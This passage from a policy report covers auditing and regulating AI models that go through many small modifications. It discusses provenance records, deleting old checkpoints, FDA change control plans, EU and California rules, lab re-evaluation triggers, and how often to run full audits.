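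One of these histories affects how far a test score can be trusted. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, trained it on data derived from IFEval, a test of instruction following, and also used IFEval to evaluate it. Another raises the legal question of whether Llama's licence terms apply, because some of the mathematics data for the model SmolLM3 passed through a filter trained with the help of a Llama model.

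The hardest parts were defining a dependency and matching inconsistent names. A paper may refer to a whole model family when the code uses one particular checkpoint, which is another reason to record hashes. ModSleuth finds only the dependencies that developers have declared, so the true number is probably higher, and a model for which it finds few may just be poorly documented.

Gaps in this history could undermine the company's removals. If a supplier trained the German adapter on text from another model, and that text contained passages from a novel the company had removed, merging the adapter might bring the passages back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that open models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to determine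 who is accountable for harm.

### Old checkpoints and the duty to delete

To undo a modification, the company needs the right weights as well as the record. Saving every checkpoint in the running example would take about 3.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Saving only the changes takes far less space. A ROME edit is the product of two vectors. For a Llama 3 model of this size, the vectors together contain 18,432 numbers, or about 74 kilobytes. The engineers can rebuild any stage of a series of such edits from f₀ and these vectors, although small rounding differences may prevent the hashes from matching.

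They may not need to store f₀ if its developer still offers it for download. A saved hash would show whether a new download is the same file.

If f₀ can reproduce personal data that someone asked the company to delete, keeping f₀ may mean the company is still storing that data. Some rules, however, require companies to keep records. For example, according to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, device manufacturers must keep records for the expected life of the device and for at least two years after release. A record of a removal doesn't have to contain the removed material, so the company can often delete the old weights and keep the log entry and test results.

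Whether a developer should keep the baseline model f₀ depends on the reason for the removal. After a copyright complaint, keeping a sealed copy of f₀ for audits and court cases may be acceptable. After a request to delete personal data, it is safer to create a new baseline. The engineers apply the removal to f₀, compare the result with f₀, save the comparison, and then delete f₀ and all other checkpoints that still contain the data.

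A new baseline makes drift harder to measure. Suppose the new baseline answers 4% of unrelated questions differently from f₀, and the deployed model later answers 12% differently from the new baseline. The deployed model could then differ from f₀ on between 8% and 16% of the questions. Auditors could measure the difference directly if they kept f₀'s answers to a fixed set of questions, provided those answers don't contain the deleted data.

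None of this applies to weights that other people have downloaded. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update, but Casper and colleagues observe that it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month.

### FDA's rules on planned changes

Many rules require a new evaluation only after a significant change, so a developer could make a long series of small changes without ever triggering one. FDA's rules for medical devices address this most directly. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorization for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. Once FDA has authorized the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new authorization. FDA's *Marketing Submission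 Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on such plans for devices that use AI.

In the version of its guidance that preceded the August 2025 reissue, FDA recommends an impact assessment in which the manufacturer compares the device with each modification to the unmodified device and weighs that modification's benefits and risks. The manufacturer also discusses how one modification affects the implementation of another and describes their cumulative impact.

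FDA recommends testing the whole device after each modification and for the planned modifications in aggregate. It also recommends comparing the new version with both the original device and the last modified version. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, each comparison missed some losses when used alone. If a modification fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the modification out. It may test again only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

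According to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the reissued guidance still includes a check that properties outside the target don't get worse, and a table that links each change to its methods. The plan should also state when the manufacturer would roll a change back.

Changes made outside a plan are also assessed together. In a draft of its guidance on software changes, FDA told manufacturers to make a new comparison at every change and to consider the cumulative impact of all changes since the last clearance, according to Arnold & Porter (2016), another law firm. In a presentation on device changes, FDA likewise tells manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes separately and together, and to compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version.

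A further rule helps prevent a gradual decline from spreading to other products. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, they must compare theirs with the version FDA cleared before those changes. But once FDA clears the changed version in a later submission, it can serve as the standard for new devices. If FDA accepted a small loss each time, the decline could therefore continue from one clearance to the next.

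Under FDA's approach, small changes are supposed to be reviewed if their cumulative effect is significant. The main weakness is that the manufacturer usually judges for itself whether the effect is significant.

This system would suit a general assistant less well. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific modifications, and the company can't list in advance edits that depend on future facts, such as the names of next year's chief executives. The company could perhaps describe a class of edits instead, with a fixed method, limits and tests.

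FDA is still considering how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asked for comments by 19 October and is not guidance. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA recognises that such a device can change through its prompts, document search and safety filters as well as its model. The options under discussion include periodically repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of answers. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

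Many medical devices will run on a model that another company can update. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA wants to know how manufacturers can detect such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Model developers might also file confidential information with FDA for manufacturers to refer to, but the manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device. Covington expects formal policy may take months or years.

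### The EU, California and the labs

The EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators will assume that a provider who follows the Code complies with the Act. In the Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to keeping their model documentation up to date. The Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Their providers commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development after release. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they should also update their safety framework after significant changes in the model.

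The safety chapter also says when a provider must update its report on a model. The provider must do so if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks, such as further training that materially changes its capabilities. Many small changes could each fall short of this threshold. But the provider must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for example if a model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed. These regular updates can catch the combined effect of small changes if the provider runs new evaluations on the current model.

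Under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025, a company that significantly modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. As a rough criterion, a modification is significant if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

The company in the running example would come nowhere near the threshold. A common estimate for training is six operations per weight per token. If f₀ has eight billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³. Even if each of the 216 modifications involved training on 100 million tokens, far more than a fact edit needs, together they would use about 10²¹ operations, or 0.4% of the threshold. The amount of computation is a poor measure of damage, because a single ROME edit can ruin a model with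 hardly any.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Computation used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications counts towards that total, so small changes can together bring a model under the law. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide what qualifies. A developer making many small changes would eventually owe a new report if it counted all changes since the last report, but might never owe one if it compared each version only with the one before.

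METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical company. The framework shows how a developer might combine the EU and Californian requirements, and includes a section on updating model reports.

Some labs' policies have included cumulative triggers for re-evaluation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment if a model had become notably more capable in risk-relevant tests, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered incremental updates with unexpectedly significant gains in capability, so someone has to notice the gain before the rule applies.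 Labs revise these policies often, so an auditor needs the version that applied when the developer modified the model.

These triggers are meant to catch dangerous new abilities, whereas interference mostly damages answers or earlier modifications. But interference can also bring back hazardous knowledge that an earlier modification removed, as happened in one of Kolbeinsson and colleagues' experiments after a single batch of unrelated edits. Neither a compute threshold nor a six-month schedule would have prompted a new test at that point.

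When re-evaluation follows fixed dates, an audit can remain in force after the model has changed. In New York City, for example, a bias audit of a hiring tool counts as evidence for up to a year, even if the model behind the tool changes the next day. Facchini therefore recommends that regulators tie new audits to changes in the model, and that providers label every response with the version that produced it.

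### How much testing to do

The evidence supports running quick tests after every modification and full audits at longer intervals. Nobody seems to have compared schedules on a real model, so the numbers that follow are only a reasonable starting point.

A cumulative trigger starts a full audit when the changes since the last one reach a set amount. Suppose each modification alters one unrelated answer in a thousand. A rule that requires an audit when a single modification alters 1% of answers would never trigger one. If engineers instead compare the current model with the last fully audited version and set the limit at 5%, an audit will be due after about 52 modifications. They need only a fixed set of a few thousand questions and the audited version's answers. Each full audit should still include a comparison with f₀ to catch slower drift.

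A limit on the number of modifications between full audits is a useful addition, since the chosen questions may miss the damage. If the company ran a full audit after every 25 modifications and another on the final model, it would run nine in two years. The number 25 is a judgement, because editing methods differ widely in how many edits can be made before the model degrades. If an audit takes two engineers three days, nine audits take 54 working days, or about an eighth of one engineer's time over the two years.

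Less frequent audits also make hidden test questions last longer. By the formula for pass-or-fail results, a hidden test set needs about 12,400 questions to cover nine versions, compared with 192,000 for all 216. The engineers can use ordinary questions for the quick tests and save the hidden ones for full audits. If they read the failed questions to find a fault, they have to replace those questions. They should also add new questions as customers find new uses for the assistant.

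Periodic rebuilding removes damage that tests may have missed. Writing the 170 current edits into a clean checkpoint in one batch would take less than half an hour with MEMIT or ENCORE, and the rebuilt model would not contain the 30 outdated edits or any damage they caused.

To avoid repeating the removals, the company could maintain a separate checkpoint with only the removals applied and start every rebuild from it. That checkpoint would still accumulate damage from successive removals, but not from edits, adapters or rounding. Every rebuilt model needs a full audit, including all the removal tests. Customers may notice that some familiar answers have changed.

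McCarty (2024), in *Industry dismayed by limits in FDA's draft guidance for PCCPs*, reports that two associations of device manufacturers objected to FDA's proposed limits on the changes that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could cover. One of them, AdvaMed, also argues that FDA's existing framework is probably sufficient for generative AI and that adding rules before anyone has identified a gap could hinder progress, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

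These groups have an interest in lighter rules, but delay does cause problems. While a correction waits for approval, the assistant keeps giving the wrong answer, and while a removal waits, it may keep exposing someone's personal data. Feng and colleagues' approval procedure also slowed real improvements.

Strict rules can block harmless changes too. If each of the 170 edit tests has an independent 1% chance of failing when nothing is wrong, at least one will fail in 82% of releases. The engineers can decide in advance how many times to repeat a failed test and how many failures to accept, but they shouldn't rerun it until it passes.

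Strict audit rules may also lead engineers to make changes where nobody tests them. If a weight edit requires a three-day audit and a new line in the system prompt requires none, engineers will tend to add the line. Yet Anthropic found that one such line had made Claude Code worse at programming. The company should match the tests to what a change could affect. Routine fact edits can go ahead after the quick tests, but a removal, a merged adapter, a new quantization or a prompt change that affects every answer should require a full audit.
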